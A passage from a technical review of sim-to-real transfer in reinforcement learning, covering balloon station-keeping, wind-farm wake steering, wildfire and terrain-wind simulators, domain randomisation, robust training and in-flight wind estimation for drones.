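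$$w_{\text{true}}=w_{\text{forecast}}+b$$

where $b$ is noise, and all three quantities vary with horizontal position, height and time. The noise is Simplex noise, a relative of the Perlin noise that makes simulated hills, so it changes smoothly from place to place and from hour to hour. The policy receives the forecast at every height, the true wind at its own height, and a measure of how uncertain each prediction is.

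Google released the simulator with agents including StationSeeker and Perciatelli44. Greaves and Castro describe learned agents that sink in the afternoon, when solar power is plentiful, and so can rise at night using almost no power. The agents could not have learned this in a simulator without a battery model.

The generated winds approximate stratospheric winds only indirectly. ERA5 approximates the real wind, the network approximates ERA5, and the noise approximates the forecast errors. A high score shows that a controller can handle the generated winds, which may differ from the real ones.

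The best-known controller to beat Perciatelli44 there has no learned policy. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that simulates the balloon's path over the next 12 hours for a candidate sequence of actions, then adjusts the sequence step by step to reduce the squared distance from the station, with a penalty for draining the battery. The balloon carries out the first 72 minutes of the plan, and the planner starts again from the new position.

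The planner and Perciatelli44 ran on the same 10,000 seeds, each a two-day flight at a random date and place within 10 degrees of the equator. The planner took about 0.13 seconds to compute each step, over a hundred times as long as Perciatelli44, but that is easily fast enough for a balloon that changes its actions every few minutes. The planner tripped the power safety limit less often, 8.7 times against 22.1 for Perciatelli44.

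| Controller | Winds | Time within 50 km |
|---|---|---|
| StationSeeker | Real, Pacific trial | 40.5% |
| Perciatelli44 | Real, Pacific trial | 55.1% |
| Perciatelli44 | Generated, 10,000 flights | 31.8% |
| Planner | Generated, 10,000 flights | 39.4% |

Perciatelli44 scored 23 points lower in the simulator than over the Pacific, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The simulator draws places and dates at random, including ones with no useful winds, while Loon picked a good site. For the same reason, the planner's simulated 39.4% can't be compared with StationSeeker's real 40.5%, and neither simulated score predicts how long a balloon would stay in range on a particular mission. With so many flights, the 95% intervals are about 0.6 points either side, but they apply only to the generated winds.

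The simulator is better suited to comparing controllers, since both are tested on the same flights, but the ranking depends on how wrong the forecasts are. Pasetsky and colleagues multiplied the noise $b$ by different factors, with 100 seeds at each level, and found that the planner's lead shrank as the noise grew. At about three times the normal level, Perciatelli44 performed better. The planner treats its predicted wind as certain and can commit to a path that is possible only in the forecast wind. Perciatelli44 limits very large wind readings before they enter its network, which the researchers suggest may help.

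An engineer choosing between the two could measure the standard deviation of $b$ in the simulator and compare it with the 3.76 and 3.24 metres per second in the drifting-balloon data. If the real errors are within about twice the simulated ones, the planner should keep its lead despite this particular mismatch. Forecasts are slightly less accurate than ERA5, which is produced after the fact. In the drifting-balloon study, the spread of position errors after a day was about 10% larger for forecasts.

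The planner also had the simulator's own equations for the balloon, an advantage it would lack in the real world. Pasetsky and colleagues tested how much this mattered by removing parts of the physics from the planner, including temperature and battery behaviour, and even the simplest version beat Perciatelli44. They also varied the planner's wind information. It did better with the winds directly above and below the balloon, corrected by recent measurements, than with the full uncorrected forecast for all places and times. Forecast errors that persist for hours would produce this result, because a correction measured now would stay useful. All of these tests were in simulation, so the planner still lacks the evidence from real winds that Perciatelli44 has.

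*Reinforcement Learning for Outdoor Balloon Navigation* describes another learned controller that has flown in physical air, on a much smaller scale. In an indoor test with an artificial wind field, the balloon came within a median of 23.4 centimetres of its target. Such a test can check the balloon's mechanics and sensors but not the weather data, because the experimenters made the wind.

### Wakes in a wind farm

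A wind turbine takes energy out of the air and leaves a *wake*, a stream of slower and more turbulent air. In large offshore farms, wakes reduce output by an estimated 10 to 20%. One way to recover some of the lost output is *wake steering*, in which the operator turns an upstream turbine slightly away from the wind to push its wake to one side. That turbine loses some power, but the turbines behind it may gain more.

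A wind farm simulator has to predict correctly how a turbine's wake moves when the turbine turns, as an invented example shows. Two turbines stand in line with the wind, and the wake of the first slows the air at the second by 25%. Power grows with the cube of wind speed, so the second turbine produces 42% as much as the first, and together they produce 1.42 times the first turbine's output. Suppose turning the first turbine reduces its power by 8% and cuts the slowdown at the second to 15%. The total rises to 1.53, a gain of 8%. If the real wake doesn't move, the first turbine still loses 8% and the second gains nothing, so the farm's output falls by 6%.

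Most of the simulators researchers use for this calculate an average, steady wake. *WFCRL* (Bizon Monroc, Bušić and colleagues, 2025) tested how policies trained on steady wakes perform in moving ones. It used two programs from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. FLORIS calculates the steady state at once, while FAST.Farm simulates wakes that wander, merge and take time to travel downstream.

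In the experiments, each turbine had its own policy, which received the local wind speed, wind direction and the turbine's angle, and could turn the turbine by up to 5 degrees per step. The turbines shared one reward, equal to total power minus a penalty for strain on the blades. Training used proximal policy optimisation, the method from the hovering-drone study, in a version where each turbine learns separately.

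On a row of three turbines exactly in line with the wind, the policies trained in FLORIS raised power by 15% in FAST.Farm, compared with pointing every turbine straight into the wind. Earlier work had found a policy that gains 21% on the same row, so the transferred policies kept much, but not all, of the possible benefit.

The researchers then let the policies keep learning in FAST.Farm for one simulated day. The average gain fell to 0%, so the extra training did not close the gap.

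Delay is a plausible cause. The turbines are 504 metres apart, so in a wind of 8 metres per second a change at the first takes at least a minute, or about 20 control steps, to reach the second. In FLORIS, a policy that turns the front turbine gets the loss and the benefit in the same step. In FAST.Farm, it gets the loss at once and the benefit much later, mixed with the effects of everything the turbines have done since. Learning from the immediate loss would push the turbines back towards facing the wind, which gives a gain of zero.

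Bizon Monroc and colleagues also trained policies on varied wind, with a new speed and direction for each episode. They write that this becomes more useful when the policy runs in the noisier winds of FAST.Farm, but their scores give only weak support for this.

| Test, separately learning turbines | 3 turbines, trained in one wind | 3 turbines, trained in varied wind | 7 turbines, trained in one wind | 7 turbines, trained in varied wind |
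|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wakes, one wind | 239.5 | 203.7 | 351.0 | 321.8 |
| Steady wakes, varied wind | 354.8 | 406.0 | 329.9 | 354.6 |
| Moving wakes, one wind | 217.4 | 218.7 | 327.4 | 317.3 |

The scores combine power and strain, and the two programs measure strain differently, so comparisons make sense only along a row and for the same number of turbines. With steady wakes, training in varied wind raised the score in varied wind and lowered it in a single wind, as one would expect. With moving wakes, it made almost no difference on the three-turbine row and lowered the score by 3% on the seven-turbine layout, which copies a farm at Ablaincourt in France.

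In a separate breakdown in the same paper, varied training instead gave 3 to 5% more power under moving wakes, but these figures cannot be reconciled with the total scores. The moving-wake test also used only one wind, the same one the single-wind policies had trained in. It could therefore show whether varied training helps a policy cope with moving wakes, but not whether it helps when both the wind and the wakes differ from training, as they would on a real farm.

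### From simulated wakes to real turbines

FAST.Farm's power predictions are within 2 to 7% of real measurements on average, although the error can reach 18% for downstream turbines in light wind. These errors are about as large as the gains from wake steering. Comparing two settings of the same farm is easier than predicting its output, because an error that affects both settings equally cancels. Bizon Monroc and colleagues say that turbine angles that raise power in FAST.Farm also raise it on real farms, but that, to their knowledge, nobody had explicitly studied whether optimised angles transfer from FAST.Farm to a real farm. Optimised angles may transfer less well because an optimiser searches for the settings with the highest simulated power, and some of those may score well only because the simulator is wrong about them.

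More recent work has made learning with moving wakes more practical, though still in simulation. Nilsen, Quick and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations*, used a moving-wake simulator in place of a real four-turbine farm. An untrained policy started 12% below the baseline of turbines facing the wind. Policies first trained to copy a steady-wake optimiser, using recordings of it running in the moving-wake simulator, started at about the baseline. Both kinds gained about 4% after 250,000 steps and more than 6% after 500,000.

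These results suggest that the collapse in the three-turbine experiment may have been partly due to too little training. One simulated day in that experiment was about 29,000 steps, far fewer than Nilsen and colleagues' policies needed. Their policies also received averages of recent measurements, which may make delayed effects easier to learn. The farms and learning methods differed too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

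At one decision every 10 seconds, the 500,000 training steps amount to 58 days of operation. Nilsen and colleagues drew every training wind from a 30-degree range of directions in which wakes matter, so a real farm would need almost two years to collect that much experience if the wind came equally often from all directions. Their final policy gained only slightly more than the 5.96% from a simple table of angles produced by the steady-wake optimiser. An operator might reasonably prefer the table, which needs no training on the farm.

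Nilsen and colleagues describe fine-tuning on a real farm as a later stage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026) studies wake steering under changing wind directions in a wind tunnel, a step between simulation and a real farm. The wakes in a tunnel are real and move, but the turbines are small and the experimenters control the wind.

Wake steering has reached commercial farms. The renewable energy company RES reports a full trial on a site with 21 turbines, where it aimed for 1% more energy a year and measured gains of up to 2.5% on some pairs of turbines. RES says more testing is needed, and it does not describe the controller as a learned policy. The simulated gains of 6% and 15% are higher partly because the researchers chose winds and layouts in which turbines often stand in each other's wakes. On a real farm, the wind often blows from directions in which steering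 adds little energy.

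## When terrain shapes the wind: wildfire and low flight

Most training environments generate the ground and the wind separately, so the hills have no effect on the air. If the wind is uniform and horizontal, it blows into the hillside on one side of a ridge and out of the ground on the other. This hardly matters for a balloon in the stratosphere, but it matters a great deal for a drone flying close to the slopes. It also matters a great deal for an agent that tracks or fights a wildfire, because wind affects how fast a fire spreads more than anything else does.

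### How hills and fires change the wind

Air speeds up over a ridge because the same flow has to pass through less space. Suppose a layer of air 400 metres deep moves at 8 metres per second towards a long ridge 100 metres high, and the top of the layer stays level. Above the crest the air has only 300 metres to pass through, so its average speed rises to 10.7 metres per second. The wind then pushes 78% harder on the 2.59 kg drone flown in the hills, which must lean six degrees instead of three. The top of a real layer of air can rise over the ridge, so these figures are only a rough guide.

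Valleys turn the wind along their length. Behind a steep ridge, the main flow can pass overhead instead of following the slope down. A rolling eddy called a rotor then forms beneath it, and the surface wind blows back towards the crest.

*Computational modeling of extreme wildland fire events* (Coen, Schroeder and colleagues, 2020) reviews simulations of large American fires that show how local terrain's effects on wind can be. In California's Tubbs Fire, the strongest winds hit secondary hilltops rather than the tall ridges, in pulses of more than 30 metres per second that came every 4 to 13 minutes. In the Redwood Valley Fire, air poured over a low part of a mountain range as a shallow, fast stream. The usual formulas for wind speed at different heights assume flat ground, a steady wind and air without warm and cold layers, and Coen and colleagues say that none of these assumptions holds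 in such flows.

A fire also makes its own wind. Hot air rises above it, and more air rushes in at the base to replace it. These winds are sometimes ten times as strong as the surrounding wind, and on a slope they can draw the fire uphill. In 2014, California's King Fire ran 25 kilometres up a canyon in one afternoon while nearby weather stations recorded weak to moderate winds. Researchers simulated the winds with and without the fire and took the difference as the fire's contribution, which was about as strong as the background wind or stronger. A simulator that takes its wind from a weather station leaves out the fire's effect on the wind, even if the station's readings are accurate.

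### Fire on a grid

Simulators that compute the fire and the air together are too slow for reinforcement learning, which needs millions of steps. Researchers use grids instead. Julian and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Distributed Wildfire Surveillance with Autonomous Aircraft using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide a square kilometre into 100 by 100 cells, each with 15 to 20 units of fuel. A burning cell uses one unit per step and goes out when it has none left. Until then, it can ignite any unburnt cell up to two cells away, with a chance $P$ that falls with the square of the distance. An unburnt cell $s$ catches fire with probability

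$$p(s)=1-\prod_{s'}\big(1-P(s,s')\big)$$

where the product runs over the burning cells $s'$ within range. Three burning neighbours that each have a 1% chance of igniting the cell give it a 2.97% chance of catching fire. Wind enters as a bias that raises $P$ downwind and lowers it upwind.

The size of that bias determines whether wind matters. Qureshi, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Aware Informative Path Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three robots to map a fire while limiting their exposure to its heat. Their ignition rule is

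$$P(\delta)=\min\left\{1,\ \alpha\,\frac{1+\delta\cdot w}{\|\delta\|^2}\right\},\qquad \alpha=0.01$$

where $\delta$ is the displacement from the burning cell to its neighbour, measured in cells, and $w$ is the wind. Each map has one wind, with a random direction and a strength between 0 and 0.1. At full strength, the next cell downwind has a chance of 0.01 × 1.1 = 1.1% per step, and the next cell upwind has 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9%. Two cells away, the chances are 0.3% and 0.2%.

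Suppose an agent could watch every ignition and knew which cell had caused it. In the strongest wind, 55% of the ignitions among these two nearest cells would be downwind, and the agent would need to see about 400 of them for that share to be two standard errors from 50%. At the average wind strength of 0.05, the downwind share would be 52.5%, and the agent would need about 1,600, which is the number of cells in the whole map. Ignitions in other directions each carry a similar amount of information, so counting them too would not help much.

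The robots get far less information about the wind. The simulator runs the fire for 80 steps and freezes it before the robots start, so the wind's only trace is the shape of the burnt patch. Even the strongest wind shifts the middle of that patch by only about half a cell. The robots also estimate the fire's intensity with a statistical method that treats all directions alike. A policy can therefore learn almost nothing about wind and loses almost nothing by ignoring it. One of the policies cut the robots' exposure by 27% compared with a rule that only seeks information, over 1,000 simulated fires that it had not trained on, but that result applies to fires in nearly still air.

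A stronger rule is easy to write. Çakır, Darvariu and colleagues (2025), in *JaxWildfire*, multiply the chance of spread by

$$e^{\alpha_1 V}\,e^{\alpha_2 V(\cos\theta-1)}$$

where $V$ is the wind speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the wind and the direction of spread, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are adjustable constants. The downwind factor is $e^{2\alpha_2V}$ times the upwind one. If $\alpha_2$ is 0.13, for illustration, a wind of 8 metres per second gives a ratio of 8 to 1. The largest ratio between adjacent cells in the path-planning rule is 1.2 to 1.

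### What wildfire environments include

Some environments add hills or more varied wind. Siedler (2022), in *Collaborative Auto-Curricula Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network Communication Layer*, trained a network of lookout towers on generated terrain, with wind made from noise and a main direction. Each of five conditions adds 20 percentage points to the chance that fire spreads to a nearby tree, including whether the tree is roughly downwind and whether it stands higher. The hills do not affect the wind. Humidity above 50% also makes spread more likely, although damp air slows real fires. Siedler describes the environment as an adjustable abstraction, not as realistic fire behaviour.

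In *PyroTrack*, Khoshdel, Luo and Afghah (2024) set the wind across a flat map with simple formulas and vary it over time as a sine wave. They say that accurate wind would need a fluid-dynamics simulation. *Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression* (Mathur, Bellary Manjunath and colleagues, 2026) uses real elevation and land cover to train an agent that drops water from a helicopter. Its wind comes from a weather dataset with one value per day for each 4-kilometre square, which is too coarse to show a single ridge or canyon.

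| Environment | Ground | Wind | Fire spread checked against real fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | Flat | One bias for the whole map | None reported |
| Qureshi and colleagues | Flat | One weak wind for the whole map | None reported |
| Khoshdel and colleagues | Flat | Formula patterns and sine waves | None reported |
| Siedler | Generated hills | Noise around a main direction | None reported |
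| Çakır and colleagues | Synthetic or real elevation | Supplied by the user, can vary by cell | Fitted to one fire |
| Mathur and colleagues | Real elevation | Regional data, 4 km and daily | None reported |

None of the six computes wind from terrain. Çakır and colleagues come closest to validating their simulator. They adjusted its constants until it matched the 2020 Bear fire, but a good fit to one fire does not show that the same constants would predict another. They also trained their agent on a different set-up, a synthetic 20-by-20-cell map with a fixed wind.

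Agreement with another simulator is even weaker evidence. *Fire spread simulations using Cell2Fire on synthetic and real landscapes* reports an average overlap score of 0.92 out of 1, but the comparison was with FARSITE, a simulator that American fire managers use, in constant weather and without hills. Leaving out hills removes a large effect on fire spread, even in still air. In simulations in *Topographic Disorder, Wind Coupling, and Directional Fire Spread* (2026), fires on ground with long ridges and valleys left elongated scars with no wind.

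Regional wind data are also least accurate over rugged ground, where terrain affects the wind most. *Diffusion posterior sampling enables zero shot kilometre scale wind forecasting* (2026) compares a weather forecast with readings from stations around Shanxi in northern China. The forecast's typical error exceeded 2 metres per second at 10.3% of stations on the flattest ground and 25.1% of those on the most rugged. The forecast's grid spacing is roughly 25 kilometres, so the error in 4-kilometre data may be smaller.

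### How local wind changes a fire forecast

Forthofer, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of three approaches for simulating fine-scale surface winds*, ran FARSITE with three kinds of wind. The first had the same speed and direction everywhere. The second came from a mass-conserving model, which adjusts the wind until as much air leaves every cell as enters it, and reproduces the speed-up over a ridge but not the eddy behind it. The third came from a momentum-conserving model, which also accounts for the forces on the air and can produce that eddy. For an area 25 kilometres square, the mass-conserving model took one or two minutes on a single processor and the momentum-conserving model took 30 to 90.

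One test was the South Canyon fire in Colorado, which killed 14 firefighters in 1994. Forthofer and colleagues simulated 16 minutes of its growth for six wind directions and measured how much of the real burnt area each simulation also burned. Excluding the best and worst directions for each wind model, the average was 47% for uniform wind, 56% for the mass-conserving model and 75% for the momentum-conserving one. A simulation could score well on this measure by burning everything, but the uniform wind scored lowest even though it burned the most land outside the real fire. The researchers also tuned the fire model separately for each wind model and chose a uniform speed that had worked well in trial runs, so the comparison was fair to the uniform wind.

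Better wind data helps less when a fire forecast runs for days. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative assessment method for firefighting danger based on numerical simulation*, simulated a 2020 fire in the canyons of Muli County, Sichuan. They compared simulations using the average wind with simulations using a terrain-shaped wind from WindNinja, a program that adjusts weather data to the local ground. The score for each simulation is twice the area shared by the real and simulated fires, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match.

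| Evening of | Average wind | Terrain-shaped wind |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 30 March | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 1 April | 0.40 | 0.44 |

By 1 April both simulated fires covered more than two and a half times the real burnt area, partly because the simulation left out the firefighters. The paper gives the fire's area as 230 hectares in one place and tens of square kilometres in another, but a units error common to all the areas would not change the scores. A bigger problem is that WindNinja's wind was about 2 metres per second faster than the wind measured at the nearest station, so the comparison changed the wind's strength as well as its pattern.

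### Predicting wind over hills in flight

A drone in flight cannot wait an hour for a wind calculation. *WindSeer* (Achermann, Stastny and colleagues, 2024) presents a neural network that uses the shape of the ground and a few measurements of horizontal wind to estimate the wind in three dimensions, and the strength of the turbulence, throughout a block of air about a kilometre across. It takes 0.021 seconds on a computer small enough for a drone to carry. The team trained it on 7,285 computed airflows over Swiss terrain, which took about 9,200 hours of processor time to produce.

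The team tested the network on real wind without retraining, first at three hilly sites with measuring masts. It received the readings from one mast and predicted the wind at the others. The baseline assumed the wind was the same everywhere. They then repeated the comparison with small fixed-wing drones in the Swiss mountains, using one aircraft's measurements to predict the wind along the flight paths.

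| Average error (m/s) | Same wind everywhere | WindSeer |
|---|---|---|
| Masts, wind speed | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| Masts, vertical wind | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Drones, wind speed | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Drones, vertical wind | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The first number in the table measures how much a uniform wind assumption can miss on real hills. On the drone flights, however, that assumption predicted wind speed better than the network did, which Achermann and colleagues attribute to gusts and sensor errors about as large as the real differences in speed between places. The network did better on vertical wind, which can push an aircraft into a slope, even though the only wind measurements it received were horizontal.

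The network's weaknesses match gaps in its training simulations. Most training patches contained a single hill or ridge, and none produced a rotor. On real terrain, the network predicted rotors poorly, and its predictions were worse when the input mast stood on the sheltered side of a hill. It also underestimated downdraughts at two of the three mast sites.

### A test with the average wind held fixed

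An engineer can measure how much a policy depends on uniform wind without real flights. The first step is to double the speed of the uniform wind and turn it by 90 degrees, to check that the simulator responds to wind at all. If the policy's score stays the same, as it probably would under the path-planning paper's ignition rule, the rest of the test will be uninformative.

The engineer then freezes the policy and runs it on the same held-out maps, from the same starting points, in three winds. The first is the original uniform wind. The second is a terrain-shaped wind, which a mass-conserving program can compute for each map in a minute or two. The engineer rescales this wind so that its average speed at flying height, or over the burnable ground for a fire, equals the uniform speed, which removes the problem in the Muli comparison. The third is the terrain-shaped wind from a different map,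 stored by height above the ground. It varies as much from place to place, but its fast and slow areas no longer match the hills.

For the drone crossing hills, the results on 200 maps might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Wind | Successful crossings |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 190 |
| Shaped by another map's hills | 184 |
| Shaped by the map's own hills | 158 |

The success rate falls by 16 points between the first row and the last. Wind that varies across the map accounts for 3 of those points, and the match between the wind and the hills accounts for the other 13. Because the same maps appear in every row, the engineer should count the maps where the result changed. If 34 crossings turned from success to failure and 2 turned from failure to success, the 95% interval for the drop is about five points either side of 16.

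If the score hardly falls, the uniform wind is probably good enough for this policy as far as steady speed-up and channelling go. The test leaves out gusts and, for a wildfire agent, the wind the fire makes. A mass-conserving program also misses the eddies behind ridges, so a drone that flies low on the sheltered side needs another run with a momentum-conserving program. That takes up to an hour and a half per map, so the engineer might start with the twenty steepest maps.

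## Training for conditions the simulator gets wrong

The test with three winds may show that the drone completes fewer crossings when the wind follows the hills. The engineer can then measure the real conditions and correct the simulator, vary during training the settings that nobody can measure, train for the worst conditions that seem possible, or use a policy that estimates the conditions in flight and adjusts to them. None of these methods requires a perfect simulator, and most projects combine several.

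### Making errors too unreliable to exploit

The idea of varying a simulator on purpose dates from the 1990s, when researchers used artificial evolution to develop robot controllers. A program scored a population of controllers in simulation, copied the better ones with random changes, and repeated this many times. Some controllers scored well by exploiting errors in the simulator.

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding noise to the simulation would prevent this. They evolved controllers for the Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, in simulations with no noise, with the level of noise they measured on the real robot, and with twice that level. They then ran the controllers on the robot and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of ten. Each score below is the average for five controllers.

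| Noise in simulation | Avoiding obstacles | Driving to a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective, and the individual failures are more informative. One controller evolved without noise always turned exactly 90 degrees, so it circled the simulated arena forever. Real turns are never exact, and the robot ended up hitting things. Another controller, evolved with double noise, depended on it. When the robot faced the lamp, both its light sensors read slightly too low to drive it forward, and only the extra noise pushed them over the threshold. The real robot jittered from side to side and hardly advanced.

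A controller can come to depend on noise that is present in every trial. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, therefore recommended varying the simulator between trials as well as adding noise within them. He divided a simulation into a *base set*, the interactions that the controller needs and the simulator models tolerably well, and *implementation aspects*, which the programmer has to specify but which have no basis in reality. The base set should vary slightly, by about as much as the programmer thinks it is wrong. The implementation aspects should vary so much that a controller can score well every time only by ignoring them.

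In one of his experiments, the Khepera drove up the stem of a T-shaped maze, passed a lamp on its left or right, and had to turn to that side at the junction. The simulation used two straight corridors instead of a junction. Once the robot had gone far enough along the first, the program turned it through 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second. The robot then had a wall in front and open space on both sides, as in the real maze, but it also had a solid wall behind it where the real maze has an opening. For that stretch of wall, the program returned high, low or random sensor readings, changing from trial to trial. The simulation took about 300 lines of code, and the controllers it produced did the task on the real robot.

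The same method could work for the air behind a ridge, which a uniform-wind simulator gets wrong. On each training flight, the engineer could give that zone a different arbitrary wind, such as a reversed flow, a downdraft or still air. A policy that succeeds on every flight must then avoid the zone or cross it with enough margin to handle any of these winds, and the engineer doesn't need to model eddies. The resulting routes are longer. If every route passes behind a ridge, training may not find a reliable policy, and Jakobi warns that too much variation has this effect.

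### Measuring what can be measured

*System identification* means running experiments on the physical machine and choosing the simulator settings that reproduce the results. The engineer could measure the 2.59 kg drone's drag by hovering it in a measured wind of 8 metres per second and recording how far it leans. If the simulator's drag figure is right, the drone should lean 3.4 degrees. If it leans 4.2 degrees, the wind is pushing with 1.87 newtons instead of 1.49, and the drag figure should be 25% higher.

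Hovering at a second wind speed tests the drag equation as well as the drag coefficient. If drag is proportional to the square of wind speed, as the equation assumes, the force should fall to a quarter when the wind speed is halved. If the force only halves, no single coefficient fits both readings, and the engineer needs a different equation.

Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, point out that a simulator with very accurate settings is still an approximation. Some settings, such as the wind on a future day, also have no fixed value to measure. But measuring first reduces the remaining uncertainty. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes a four-legged robot for which randomising the physics was not enough. The researchers first had to improve their model of the motors, and then randomised only what was still uncertain. The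 review also describes SimOpt, a method that adjusts the distribution of randomised settings until simulated movements match recorded real ones.

### An average or a worst case

*Domain randomisation* became popular through computer vision. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They hoped that, with enough variety in training, the real world would look like one more variation.

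For control, write $\xi$ for the simulator's settings, such as wind speed and drag, and $J(\pi,\xi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under those settings. Domain randomisation draws $\xi$ from a distribution $p$, usually once per episode, and looks for the policy with the best average:

$$\pi_{\text{avg}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

Loon's lasting errors in the forecast wind were a randomisation of this kind. *Robust training* instead fixes a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible settings and looks for the policy whose worst result is best:

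$$\pi_{\text{rob}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi\in\mathcal{U}}\;J(\pi,\xi)$$

The two can choose different policies. The table below gives invented scores, out of 100, that reward a drone for arriving safely and for arriving soon in three equally likely winds. The last column gives the largest gap, across the three winds, between each policy's score and the score of the best policy for that wind.

| Route | Light wind | Moderate wind | Strong wind | Average | Worst score | Largest shortfall |
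|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and fast | 100 | 90 | 30 | 73 | 30 | 25 |
| Middle | 85 | 80 | 45 | 70 | 45 | 15 |
| High and slow | 60 | 60 | 55 | 58 | 55 | 40 |

Domain randomisation leads to the low route and robust training to the high one. An engineer who wants to minimise the largest shortfall would pick the middle route, which neither method produces.

The average score depends on how often each wind occurs in training. If light and moderate wind stay equally common, the low route has the best average until strong wind makes up more than 45% of flights. Robust training doesn't need these frequencies, but its result depends on which extreme winds the set includes. If the engineer adds a storm in which every policy scores 0, all three worst scores become 0 and give no basis for choosing a policy. The set should therefore include only winds that the drone has enough thrust to survive.

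### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, studied how much worse a policy trained by domain randomisation can perform in the real world than the best possible policy there. Unlike the performance gap, this shortfall is the difference between two policies in the real world.

Suppose the simulator has $M$ equally likely settings, and some policy falls short of the best policy for each setting by at most $C$. The policy with the best average has an average shortfall no larger than that policy's, so at most $C$. Its shortfalls therefore add up to at most $M\times C$, and since none of them is negative, no single one can exceed that total. In the table, the middle route has $C=15$ and there are three winds, so the low route, which has the best average, cannot fall short by more than 45 in any of them. Its largest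 shortfall is 25.

Chen and colleagues then construct a policy with a small $C$. It uses its memory of the episode so far to learn which setting it is in, and acts accordingly. The result for $M$ settings and an episode of $H$ steps is

$$\text{shortfall}=O\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right)$$

where $O$ means "at most a constant times". Making the episode four times longer only about doubles the total loss, so the loss per step roughly halves. The constant $D$ limits how many steps it takes, on average, to get from any state to any other with a suitable policy. No training method can avoid a loss that grows with the square root of $H$ in the hardest cases. If the settings are clearly distinguishable, though, the loss grows much more slowly.

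The theorem holds only if the policy has memory, one of the settings is the real world, and the agent can recover from any state. Flying among hills violates the last condition because a crashed drone can't fly back to where it was. Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the episode. The theorem also applies only to the policy that does best on average across the settings, which training may not find.

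If reality lies slightly outside the set, the simulation lemma can still limit the extra loss.

### When the simulator lacks the effect

If a simulator has a structural error, randomising its settings cannot cover reality, however wide the ranges are. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, using a 32-kilogram, six-legged robot. They randomised the usual settings, including joint inertia, motor strength and *viscous* friction, which grows with a joint's speed. The policy did well in a second simulator. On the physical robot, it could walk backwards but fell when walking forwards.

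Hu and colleagues measured the joints by driving them back and forth and fitting the equations of motion. The seals that keep water out of the motors caused a large friction that was nearly the same at any speed. In the lower leg joints it was about 0.44 newton-metres, nine times as much as in a common robot dog. They call it static friction, and their simulator had no term for it.

No range of viscous friction can reproduce the effect of Coulomb friction. With the measured values, a viscous term that matches the total friction at 1 radian per second gives about a ninth of the correct friction at 0.1 radians per second and three times the correct friction at 5 radians per second.

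When Hu and colleagues first added the measured friction to the simulator, the robot stood still throughout training. They think the friction suppressed the small, random movements with which learning starts. They then drew the friction from a wide range that began at zero, which gave the policy some easy episodes to learn from. The robot then walked stably and climbed stairs. They give no trial counts, so the result shows that the missing friction term mattered but not how reliable the final policy is.

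### What wide ranges cost

The theory suggests that making the range enormous isn't a safe way to ensure that it contains the real world. For settings that vary continuously, Chen and colleagues replace $M$ with one divided by the share of draws that land close to reality. If the real wind is 8 metres per second and "close" means within 1, a range of 0 to 10 gives a share of one fifth and a range of 0 to 40 gives one twentieth, so the upper limit on the loss is four times as large for the wider range. Five independent settings with a share of one fifth each would multiply $C$ by 3,125. Actual losses may be far smaller than these upper limits.

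Wide training ranges also make policies too cautious. If an unexpected wind pushes the 2.59 kg drone for two seconds before the drone reacts, it drifts about 1.2 metres at a wind speed of 8 metres per second and about 4 metres at 15 metres per second. A policy trained on winds up to 15 metres per second that can't tell a calm day from a windy one has to stay 4 metres from the rock on every flight, and may avoid gaps it could fly through in calm air.

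One remedy is to widen the ranges gradually. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes automatic domain randomisation, which widens them as the policy improves. Researchers used it to train a robot hand to handle a Rubik's Cube. Gradual widening makes learning easier, but without information about the wind, the policy still needs the same 4-metre margin at the end of training.

### Estimating the wind in flight

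A drone can estimate the force of the wind without a wind gauge by comparing the acceleration its thrust and tilt should produce with the acceleration its sensors measure. The difference is mostly due to the air. Neural-Fly (O'Connell et al., 2022) is the best-known earlier system to use this method. It learned patterns in the leftover force before flight, then adjusted how much of each to apply during flight. Two drone systems from 2026 instead keep their networks fixed in flight and update only an estimate of the wind or its effect.

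*Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* trains a network to estimate the mean wind from the last six seconds of the drone's motion and motor commands, along with averages over the previous 10 and 30 seconds. The network trained on simulated flights in von Kármán turbulence, with 1,000 combinations of wind speed, direction and other conditions. In winds held out from training, its error was 0.40 metres per second when averaged over a whole flight and 1.05 metres per second at a given moment. The second figure probably better reflects the error in what the controller receives, since the controller uses a running estimate smoothed over about three seconds.

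A policy then adds corrections to the commands of a conventional controller that has no wind information. The test compared the two on 225 pairs of simulated flights, with the same wind and sensor noise in each pair. The table gives the typical distance in metres from the planned path for three of the five wind speeds and for all five together.

| Mean wind (m/s) | Conventional controller | Policy, wind estimate set to zero | Policy with wind estimate |
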